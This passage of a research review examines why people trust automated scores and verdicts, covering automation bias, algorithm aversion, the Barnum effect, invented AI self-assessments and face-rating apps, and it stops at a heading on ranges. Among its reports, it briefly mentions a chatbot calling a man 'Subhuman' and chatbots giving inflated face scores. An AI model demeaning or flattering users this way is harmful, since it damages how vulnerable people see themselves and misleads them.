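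In an invented example, a listener initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to know a price or to be guessing, so the odds are 1 to 1. Advisers who know give an exact price 80% of the time, and advisers who are guessing do so 30% of the time. An exact answer therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser knows by 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%.

Now suppose that a face app, like the seven people who never rounded, always shows one decimal, whether the photo is a sharp, well-lit portrait or a blurry snapshot. The chance of a decimal is 100% whether or not the app has a sound basis for its score, so the ratio is 1 and the probability that it has one stays at 50%. A user who reacts to 6.3 as he would to a friend's "63 dollars" is applying a rule that works a little for friends to an app for which it doesn't work at all.

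People have reasons to round their estimates that don't apply to software. A friend who says she'll arrive in "115 minutes" risks looking foolish if she is late, and working out the exact figure takes effort. Software can add a second or third decimal with almost no extra computation and no risk of embarrassment.

Some users may interpret a number as more exact when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. *Imprecise personae* found that people interpret the same number more exactly when the speaker seems nerdy than when the speaker seems relaxed. The experiment used human characters, but an app that draws a grid over someone's face and lists the angle of the jaw probably resembles the nerdy speaker more.

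A chatbot is a harder case than a fixed display, because it can choose between "about 130" and "127". Its choice might carry some information, since it learned from human writing, where writers who give exact numbers are knowledgeable slightly more often than not. A researcher could test this by asking a chatbot many questions with known answers and checking whether its exact answers are closer to the truth than its round ones. But the result would not apply when a user asks for a score to one decimal place, because the chatbot would then include the decimal to meet the request, however little evidence it had.

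## When do people defer to an automated score of someone else?

A recruiter with 200 applications to get through opens one and finds a "fit score" of 84 at the top. If she goes along with the score instead of reading the CV and forming her own view, it may be because the number looks exact or because a machine produced it. The experiments below address the second reason. They tested how people respond to automated advice, mostly about strangers, but didn't compare precise scores with round ones or score the participants themselves.

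*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that when work arrives already scored, a reviewer's task can shift from forming a judgment to contesting one. The scores can help if they draw attention to unusual cases, but they can also narrow the review to whatever the machine measured.

### How automation bias works

Much of the early research on automation bias was about aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from a machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The recruiter makes a commission error if she rejects a good candidate because of a low score, and an omission error if she overlooks a fake degree because the software didn't flag it.

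In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or map.

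Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100. The students could rely on it too much even while underestimating it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up experiment, giving the pilot a human co-pilot did not reduce either kind.

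The students may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the aid anyway. To test these explanations, Skitka used written scenarios that showed people both sources. In one, 61 students imagined running a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The scenario included how often each source was right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.04, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. Similar scenarios about a plane and a car gave the same result.

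Skitka concludes that automation bias comes mainly from not seeking other evidence, rather than from discounting it. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and comparing two percentages is easier than flying a plane, so people under pressure might still discount evidence they have seen.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, also emphasises attention. It treats automation bias and complacency together, though researchers had usually studied them separately, and finds that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. By that account, the recruiter would be more likely to check a score if she had 5 applications instead of 200.

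### Towards algorithms or away from them?

A well-known series of experiments suggests that people can trust machines too little, the opposite of automation bias. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants watch forecasts being made by a statistical model, a human, both or neither. One task was to predict how well MBA students had done from their application data. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

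In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants could revise their estimates after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but participants moved further towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. This happened when they guessed a person's weight from a photo, forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction.

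Both results can be right because the studies had different designs. Dietvorst and his colleagues let participants see the model make mistakes before an all-or-nothing choice, while Logg and her colleagues let people move part of the way towards advice without seeing its track record. Logg and her colleagues also found that people preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's.

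*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that stakes explain the difference, because a bad admissions decision does more harm than a bad guess about a song. But Dietvorst's participants were predicting results for a bonus, not deciding whom to admit, so the stakes for them were small in both cases.

Participants preferred the algorithm for predicting romantic attraction, which is a very subjective task. This is evidence against another proposal, that people resist algorithms in subjective tasks, which would predict resistance to face scores. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) attributes the proposal to a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues.

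Researchers usually treat algorithm aversion as a mistake because the algorithm is at least as good as the human. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 136 studies of health-related predictions, in which algorithms beat clinicians in 64 studies and did about equally well in another 64. No comparable evidence supports an IQ guessed from a chat, so someone who ignores such a guess isn't making that mistake.

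### Predicting second dates

Ahn and colleagues tested how 1,511 people used an AI's predictions about couples who had met at a speed-dating event. Participants read about each couple, including how the man and woman had rated each other on attractiveness, intelligence and four other qualities. They estimated the chance that the couple would want a second date, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. The AI had been right about 79% of the time in tests.

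The researchers measured reliance with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved half the distance to that estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means copying it.

Some participants saw which factors had driven the AI's predictions, but these explanations had no reliable effect on the weight of advice. Others learned after each couple whether there had been a second date. They saw that the AI was sometimes wrong but more often right, and they gave its advice more weight, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

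Participants still gave the AI less weight for the next couple if following it had made their estimate worse. Trust fell after a failure but rose overall, so Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, overstates the effect when it describes this as "distrusting AI if it failed even once".

Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of responses that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. In Knowledge at Wharton's example of overshooting the estimate, someone starts at 25%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and moves to 75%, a weight of 2.

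What Ahn and colleagues call over-trust can be reasonable. Someone who has seen the AI be right several times might decide that its estimates are too cautious. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the benefit of advice grew until the weight people gave it reached about 2, then declined.

Unlike the participants in this study, people who use automated scores to judge others often can't learn from results. A recruiter may discover that someone she hired was a poor choice, but she will rarely find out how a rejected candidate would have done.

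### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

To detect deference, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. But people can agree with an AI without deferring to it. If a person and an AI each got 70% of yes-or-no decisions right independently, they would agree 58% of the time even if the person never saw the AI's answers.

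A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the system labels the case a mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close it.

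For some time the system calculated certain inputs wrongly, often recording a zero for families that had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Its data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but among families that the model would have placed in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

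The workers didn't follow the score blindly, however. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others they visited, which suggests that the workers had noticed real problems.

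An error here means a difference from the score the model was meant to produce, and even that score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. Some scores also differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when someone else became the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation prompted such a change, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the wrongly recorded zeros.

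De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation for the overrides fits Skitka's account of automation bias. Workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers don't know whether workers hired later would do as well.

People don't always override scores fairly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In their own study of the hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the tool differently for Black and white children.

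Some recent hiring research measures the results of using AI rather than how much recruiters defer to it. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. The reports contained information that a CV lacks, so recruiters may have gained from reading them without deferring to the AI's opinion. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined shortlists on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters' own lists treated women and men more fairly than the AI's did, and more human deliberation made them fairer still. Deferring to the AI could therefore improve one aspect of hiring and worsen another.

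### When an AI calls someone a liar

The hotline's tool didn't show a confidence level. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) varied how confident an AI appeared. In the study, 373 people each judged ten statements, half of them lies, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Beside each statement, a slider from "lie" to "truth" showed the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector. The closer the marker was to either end, the more confident the AI appeared. Participants answered on an identical slider. The researchers had invented the AI and told some participants it was 54% accurate and the rest that it was 89% accurate.

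People's answers were further from the 89% AI's verdicts when it was more confident, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. On a 100-point scale, participants ended up 8 points from its least confident accusations of lying and 26 points from its most confident ones. For the 54% AI, the gap grew from 6 to 40 points. Participants stayed closer to confident verdicts that a statement was true, ending up 15 points away for the 89% AI and 23 for the 54% AI.

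This sounds as if confidence made people reject the AI, but the measure is misleading. When the AI's marker is at the end of the slider, almost any other answer is far from it. The average answers can be estimated by adding the reported gaps to the midpoint of each confidence band, with 0 for a certain lie and 100 for a certain truth:

| AI's verdict | AI's position | People's answer, 54% AI | People's answer, 89% AI |
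|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |
| Lie, barely confident | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Truth, barely confident | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Truth, very confident | 95 | 72 | 80 |

As the AI that was 89% accurate grew more confident in its accusations, people's answers moved from 53 to 31, well onto the "lie" side, though not as far as the AI did. With the AI that was 54% accurate, answers moved only from 51 to 45. That small shift was sensible, since an AI that is right 54% of the time is little better than a coin toss, however confident it looks.

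People were less accurate because they didn't always follow the better AI's verdicts. Loconte and colleagues measured how well answers separated true statements from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI that was 89% accurate scored 0.90 alone, while people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the AI that was 54% accurate, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

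A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, cited by Loconte and colleagues, found that combining people and AI tends to help when people are better at the task alone and to hurt when the AI is better. People are poor at detecting lies, but many don't know it. In a lie-detection study, participants who rated their own ability more highly relative to the AI's made judgments that differed more from the AI's, with a correlation of 0.34.

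### What changes how much people defer

According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, hard tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, while having to justify a decision to others can reduce it. It therefore matters how easily people can check a score. A hotline worker can check one against the family's file, but a manager who receives only a "leadership score" from a video interview would have to interview the candidate again.

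Experts tend to defer less. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that algorithm aversion is often stronger among specialists. Whether this helps depends on how good the score is. The experienced forecasters in Logg and her colleagues' study relied less on good advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate, while the hotline workers' experience probably helped them spot bad scores. An experienced recruiter would have been right to distrust Crystal's personality scores, some of which changed with the file format.

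Errors also lower trust, but only when people can see them. In the speed-dating experiments, trust fell after a failure only among participants who learned the outcomes. Someone judging a colleague by an AI's personality score usually gets no such feedback. The simplest warning sign is inconsistency, such as two different scores for the same CV, but people see it only if they ask for the score twice.

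People also seem to resist a score when acting on it could do harm they would regret. Loconte and colleagues suggest that their participants hesitated to call someone a liar because people normally assume honesty and a false accusation has social consequences. Their experiment didn't vary those consequences, and nobody suffered if a participant was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that judges in Maryland tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were too high by mistake but followed some that were too low.

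The hotline workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, possibly because they feared leaving a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit. A wrongly recorded zero may also have been easier to spot.

Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues in which people were more willing to accuse others of lying when they had an AI to support them. Those who chose to see the AI's verdict followed its accusations more often than those who saw it automatically. People who ask for a verdict may already be more inclined to trust it, which could explain the difference.

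Viewers of the Korean services that compare users' looks have also chosen to see the scores, and they risk little by believing that a stranger is a 4 out of 10. The reluctance that may have held back the lie-detection participants would probably be weaker among these viewers, although none of these experiments tested face scores.

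## Why do people believe AI verdicts about themselves?

A woman who asks a chatbot how extraverted she is can check the answer against decades of memories, whereas viewers of a live face-rating contest know almost nothing about the strangers on their screens. The chatbot has only an hour of her typing to go on. Yet people have accepted descriptions of themselves that researchers had invented, and some have set aside their own impression of how they felt because a machine displayed a different reading.

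People's memories don't tell them everything about themselves. To say whether they are more extraverted than most, they would have to know how others feel at parties, but they only see how others act. Judging their own looks is even harder, because they can't see their faces as a stranger would. An outside verdict could tell them something new, so it isn't foolish to listen, but they lack the knowledge they would need to notice if it was wrong.

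The studies below tested how people react to verdicts about themselves. A few also varied whether the verdict came from AI or another source. None varied numerical precision.

### One sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. He mentioned his personality test, which covered things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and the students asked to take it. A week later, each of the 39 students got a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most from an astrology book Forer found at a newsstand.

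Before the students could compare notes, they rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. In Forer's class, 38 students accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Another statement described the reader as outgoing at times and reserved at others, which fits almost anyone. The students were somewhat selective, and only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

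A statement that fits nearly everyone also fits the reader, so the reader is right to agree with it. Forer objected to people treating that agreement as proof that the test works. The students' ratings of his test had no detectable relation to how many statements they had accepted. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Similarly, a user who finds a chatbot's description of her personality accurate may be more willing to believe its next answer, that her IQ is 127.

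Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research that followed and defended the participants, arguing that people accept many of these statements because they are true and would reject a specific false one, such as that they have one brown eye and one grey. When Roger Greene and colleagues asked students directly whether a general sketch described them as unique individuals, they mostly recognised that it didn't. The students rated such sketches as more accurate than their real questionnaire results, but less individual. However, people may not think about uniqueness unless a researcher asks about it.

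Forer's students read vague statements about themselves, and he complained that such universal statements lack the "quantitative specification" that would tell one person from another. A face score of 6.3 seems to supply that, so the Barnum effect can't by itself explain why someone would believe the number. The effect more likely works through the sentences around the number, for example if an app tells the 15-year-old boy that he has strong features but hasn't yet made the most of them.

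Forer also found that some students later remembered believing the sketch less than they had. Three weeks after the trick, 32 of the students wrote down the ratings they remembered giving. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered a lower number. If adults are surveyed about whether they used to believe a face app, the results could miss some believers for the same reason.

### A personality profile from posts

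In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues studied how people reacted to KnowMe, their program that inferred people's personality and values from the words in their social media posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, Warshaw interviewed 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area after an iPad app had profiled them.

Volunteers found their profiles, each a short paragraph of text, "creepily accurate". They could correct the profiles but felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) adds that users hesitated to make changes even when they disagreed with the profile or thought it made them look bad. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

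KnowMe may have picked up something real about these people, so their trust wasn't necessarily misplaced. A researcher could separate insight from the Barnum effect by showing each volunteer two profiles, their own and a stranger's, and asking which was theirs. Greene and colleagues did something similar with questionnaire results in 1979, giving students their real profile and one with every score reversed. Older students reliably picked out the real one, but second-year students barely could, and they were better at recognising their aptitude test results than their personality test results.

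### A mood meter that moved at random

Springer and colleagues tested a system that had no insight into its users. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the page moved as they typed, and a caption described it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters. Because it ignored short words, it seemed to skip uninformative ones like "the".

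The median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, Springer's own summary of the work, describes "a lot of users" as fooled, but that can't be many out of 12 people. Four were contacts of the researchers, who changed the page after each of those four had tried it. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody rated the same gauge without being told it was intelligent, so we can't tell how much that claim affected the ratings. A gauge that moves up or down at random will also match a clearly happy or clearly sad text about half the time.

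Agreement mattered a great deal in the follow-up. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a working meter, trained on 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own mood. It was not very accurate, missing by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100. In the larger of their two experiments, 41 people each wrote about 100 words on an emotional experience, and their median rating of the meter was "accurate".

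Participants also rated how positive their text was and how positive the meter had judged it to be. Some saw only the gauge, and for them the gap between the two ratings had a correlation of −0.90 with how accurate they thought the meter was. The others saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed its effect on the gauge, and for them the correlation was only −0.18. The researchers' regression model gives roughly these accuracy ratings, on a seven-point scale:

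| Gap between the user's own view and the meter's | Gauge only | Gauge and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

People who saw only the gauge already had an opinion of their own writing and rated the gauge lower when its reading didn't match, so they were hardly deferring to it. This makes the random gauge's 5 out of 7 less alarming. But it also means that a user's praise mostly shows that the system's judgment matched their own, so an app could get excellent reviews by guessing what its users already think.

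The highlighting made users who disagreed with the meter more forgiving, apparently because they could see how it had gone wrong. In the smaller experiment, one of the 12 students had written about a best friend's arrest. After working out that the meter had counted "best friend" as good news, the student no longer seemed to think it was broken. The highlighting had the opposite effect on users who agreed with the overall result, because the colours drew their attention to mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter had treated "thrilled" as a positive word.

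### A label for a bodily signal

People are less sure what a faster pulse or sweaty palms mean than whether a paragraph they wrote is sad, and Victoria Hollis and colleagues found clearer deference to a system's interpretation of these bodily signals. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), they gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures how well the skin conducts electricity. Conductance rises with sweat, which may come from excitement or worry. One version of the system presented the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", another as a sign of being "stressed", and a third gave no label.

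In one study, an emotion tracker showed participants sensor data with a verbal label, and the emotions they reported shifted with the label. Participants described ways of testing the system but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgment because they thought the system had privileged information about their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected emotion trackers to measure emotional experience objectively.

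This is better evidence of influence than the random gauge because the researchers compared different labels. But it still relies on self-reports, and someone who has just read that she is stressed may report stress partly to be agreeable.

### Invented predictions from AI and the stars

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Each then read three predictions of how they would invest in future, which supposedly came from astrology, the personality test and an AI that had analysed their play.

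The researchers had written all three predictions in advance, as text without numbers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors whose portfolios would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Apart from a flowery opening and the name of the source, the three predictions made nearly identical claims.

The main outcome was perceived validity, a 1-to-7 score combining how convincing and how accurate people found a prediction. In the researchers' model, a typical woman with a bachelor's degree gave a positive AI prediction 5.10. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI. The personality test scored about the same as AI, so people didn't treat AI as uniquely authoritative. A negative prediction scored 1.19 points lower than a positive one, which puts a negative AI prediction at about 3.9, just below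 neutral.

People also rated the source's reliability 0.91 points lower than the prediction's validity, so they could find a prediction convincing while doubting its source. By contrast, Forer's most critical student doubted the sketch but not the test that had supposedly produced it.

People who believed the AI prediction tended to believe the astrological one too, which Lee and colleagues call "rational superstition". This is partly because the three predictions gave almost the same description, and someone who thinks of herself as a rational investor would agree with it whoever it came from. But belief in AI predictions also rose with belief in the paranormal. People who scored 40 points higher on the paranormal belief scale, which ran from 15 to 95, rated the validity of the AI predictions about 0.8 points higher on average. Doing well on reasoning puzzles and enjoying hard thinking made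 no clear difference.

Older studies also give little reason to think that people believe a result more when it is attributed to a machine. Dickson and Kelly describe three that varied whether a computer or a person had supposedly scored a test, and none found a significant difference in how readily people accepted the result. One team had expected a computer's prestige to make unflattering results easier to accept, but it didn't. Those computers printed test scores and couldn't hold a conversation, so the findings may not carry over to chatbots.

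### Why a wrong verdict can seem right

One of the best-supported explanations is that people are uncertain about themselves. Some of the evidence comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with it, and the other had more children to support. Before choosing, participants answered some questions and then read a one-sentence assessment that supposedly came from AI. The assessment said, at random, either that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents, or the reverse.

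Some participants had to say immediately whether they agreed. About 73% of those given the first assessment agreed with it, as did 69% of those given the second. The two assessments contradict each other, so if people knew their own priorities, the figures should total no more than 100%. They total 142%, which suggests that at least four people in ten would have agreed with whichever assessment they got. That share is approximate because each group had only 60 to 70 people and the paper's counts for these groups don't quite match its group sizes.

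Most people have never ranked life expectancy against dependents, so they had no settled opinion for the sentence to contradict. They probably also have no settled opinion on whether their IQ is 127 or their attractiveness is 6.3, and few could explain why 5.8 would be more accurate than 6.3.

Interviewees repeatedly express a belief that the system can detect something hidden. Three of the 12 people who used the random gauge wrote as though it had detected how they really felt, beyond what their words showed. One thought the text deserved a near-neutral reading but mentioned that the week had been emotionally hard, which would explain the lower reading. Some participants in the skin-sensor study reasoned the same way. These accounts are consistent, but Whittaker was an author of all four studies of KnowMe, the mood meters and the skin sensor, and nobody has measured how common the belief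 is.

This belief makes a verdict very hard to refute, because a verdict that matches the user's own view seems accurate and one that doesn't seems to reveal something she had missed. The belief may also explain why people don't mind that a system has so little information about them. Dickson and Kelly mention a 1973 experiment in which people judged a short personality test to be more accurate and deeper than longer ones.

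Several users of the random gauge tried testing it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise both times and concluded that the algorithm considered family and trust to be good things. Suppose someone tries three words, and each time the needle has an even chance of moving the expected way. It will pass all three tests only one time in eight, so a strict tester would usually reject the gauge. But someone who counts the hits and explains away the misses needs only one pass to find some support, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

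Some users explained away the meter's misses. "I did not give it enough to work with," wrote one. Another called it somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, but concluded in the same sentence that it was rather accurate. These remarks show that people can make excuses for a system, but a dozen volunteers are too few to show how often they do. In the later experiment with the working meter, 17 of the 41 participants said they had changed their writing to influence it, and this made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought it was. That meter did respond to positive and negative words, so their attempts to influence it may have worked.

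The boy with the face score might naturally test the app by taking another selfie in better light. If the score rises, he may conclude that the app can recognise a good picture of him. He would learn more by submitting the same picture twice, or by uploading photos of people whose looks he has already ranked.

Preference for flattering results has the most experimental support. Dickson and Kelly list half a dozen studies in which people accepted favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones, and Lee and colleagues found a large gap when they assigned predictions at random. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee's 2024 master's thesis, reports that people also found positive predictions more personal, reliable and useful. The thesis describes the same 238 people as the study by Lee and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

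It is less clear that people believe these results because they are pleasant. Some of the researchers in Dickson and Kelly's review pointed out that favourable statements are often true of more people. Most adults probably think they are reasonably sensible with money, so a prediction that they will be impulsive contradicts what they already believe about themselves. To tell flattery from plausibility, researchers would have to test whether people with a low opinion of themselves in the relevant respect also prefer the kinder verdict.

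Generous scores should be easier to believe than harsh ones. The general chatbots tested on faces gave much higher scores than human raters did, so they may be more convincing than a more accurate system would be.

### What a false verdict changes

People may accept a verdict without changing what they do. In the kidney experiments, the sentence credited to AI had little effect on what people chose. In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read their random assessment and then made the same ten choices again. Their choices didn't shift, perhaps because they already knew what they thought after just deciding the same ten cases.

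In the second experiment, with 322 people, the assessment came before any choices. People who read that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the patient expected to live longer in 56% of choices, compared with 45% for people who got no assessment. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the opposite assessment had no reliable effect. In a third experiment, with 369 people, the AI's sentence about life expectancy again made no reliable difference (45% compared with 40%). The same sentence attributed to "expert psychologists" raised the figure to 60%. Chan and colleagues note that the word "expert" might explain the increase.

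Other false verdicts have changed how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. On a later questionnaire, those with the "high" profile rated themselves higher on these traits. Chan and colleagues cite research in which random results on a political version of the Implicit Association Test affected how politically engaged people were. They also cite a study in which people received a false report that they held political views opposite to those they had stated. The effect lasted longer if people had explained why they held the reported view. A chatbot that asks users to reflect on why they are so introverted might entrench a wrong verdict in the same way, though none of these studies tested that.

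The strongest effects come from false feedback about the body. In 2014 Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal gave some of their 164 participants an invented figure for how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. One group heard 28.7%, supposedly better than average, and another heard 16.2%, supposedly worse. The first group did better on tests of adding up spoken numbers and producing words quickly, but two other tests showed no effect. How well people thought they had slept didn't predict their results.

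In 2018 Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist-worn sleep tracker and then told them, regardless of the data, that they had slept well or badly. Those told they had slept badly reported feeling less alert and sleepier during the day, and in a worse mood, than those told they had slept well. Participants rated themselves, so some of the difference could come from a wish to give the expected answer.

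Politeness is less likely to explain the results that Bradley Turnwald, Alia Crum and colleagues published in 2019. They took DNA samples and then told people, at random, that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene related to obesity. In one experiment, 116 people ran on a treadmill, and in another, 107 people ate a meal. The result they were given affected how long the runners lasted and how their lungs performed, as well as how full the eaters felt and their bodies' measurable response to the food. Some of these effects were larger than those of the participants' actual genes.

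Those participants had better reasons to believe than most users of a face app, because they had given a sample to a laboratory that could test it. The kidney experiments suggest that people give less weight to a sentence from an unknown AI. The outcomes also differ. Someone who expects to tire early may ease off on a treadmill without noticing, while choosing between two patients requires a deliberate decision. Lee's thesis proposes an experiment on whether AI predictions make investors behave as predicted, an outcome that would fall between these two.

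### Words, gauges and digits

Draganich and Erdal's experiment is one of the few that used a decimal in the verdict. A percentage like 28.7 sounds as if it came from an instrument, which may have helped to persuade people. But we can't tell from the experiment whether it did, because nobody heard "about 30%" or "more than average" instead. None of the other studies here compared decimals, round numbers and words in verdicts about the participant either.

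People can believe a verdict about themselves even when it contains no numbers. Forer's sketch and Lee and colleagues' predictions contained no scores, and Turnwald and colleagues' participants responded physically to being called "high-risk" or "protected". An app that replaced 6.3 with "slightly above average" could still mislead its users if the phrase wasn't based on a valid measurement.

The effect of precise numbers on a stranger's credibility might be stronger when the number describes the listener, because people can't easily judge what they would score. It might be weaker if people mainly ask whether a verdict is good or bad news and barely look at the decimal. A simple experiment could settle this by giving people the same invented verdict on a harmless trait as "73.4 out of 100", "about 70 out of 100" or "fairly high", and explaining the deception afterwards. It would need to measure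 both belief and some later choice, since the kidney experiments show that people can agree with a verdict without acting on it.

### Distress among users of face-rating apps

Unlike these experiments, the accounts of young people distressed by face-rating apps consist of users' testimony and clinicians' opinions. Austria's article is a nurse's opinion, The Korea Times reports on mockery in live contests, and White reports on the chatbot that called a man "Subhuman". These reports establish that such things happen, but they can't show how often the scores cause distress or how many users dismiss the scores and delete the app.

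Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A teenager who is already unhappy with his looks is probably more likely to download a face-rating app and to feel bad afterwards, whatever score it gives him. In the live contests, the mockery could hurt even a contestant who thinks the score is nonsense, so being upset isn't evidence of believing it.

It would be unethical for researchers to settle the question by giving random low scores to 15-year-olds. They could instead measure how users feel about their looks before they start, then follow them for several months. They could also have a company hide the number from a random half of its adult users and show that half only general grooming advice.

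Experiments on other verdicts give reason for concern about face scores. On average, people resist bad news about themselves, which should protect most users from a low score. But people who saw only Springer and Whittaker's gauge judged it by whether it matched their own opinion, and a low score would match the opinion of a boy who already thinks he is ugly. The users most likely to believe a low score may therefore be the ones it would hurt most.

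## Do ranges, hedges and warnings correct over-trust?

An app that rates faces might show a 6.3 to a boy who already thinks he is ugly. It could soften the score with a margin of error, an "I'm not sure" or a disclaimer. It could also explain the score, or ask him to rate himself before he sees it.

Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but rarely on systems that score the participants themselves. Of the studies below, only Springer and Whittaker's used such a system, a mood meter they built. Two others concern the precision of published statistics, and most of the rest concern automated advice about facts or strangers.

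When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a remedy makes people follow wrong answers less often without discouraging them from following right ones. Lowering trust in all of the output is easier, but it helps only if none of the output deserves trust.

### Ranges around a number

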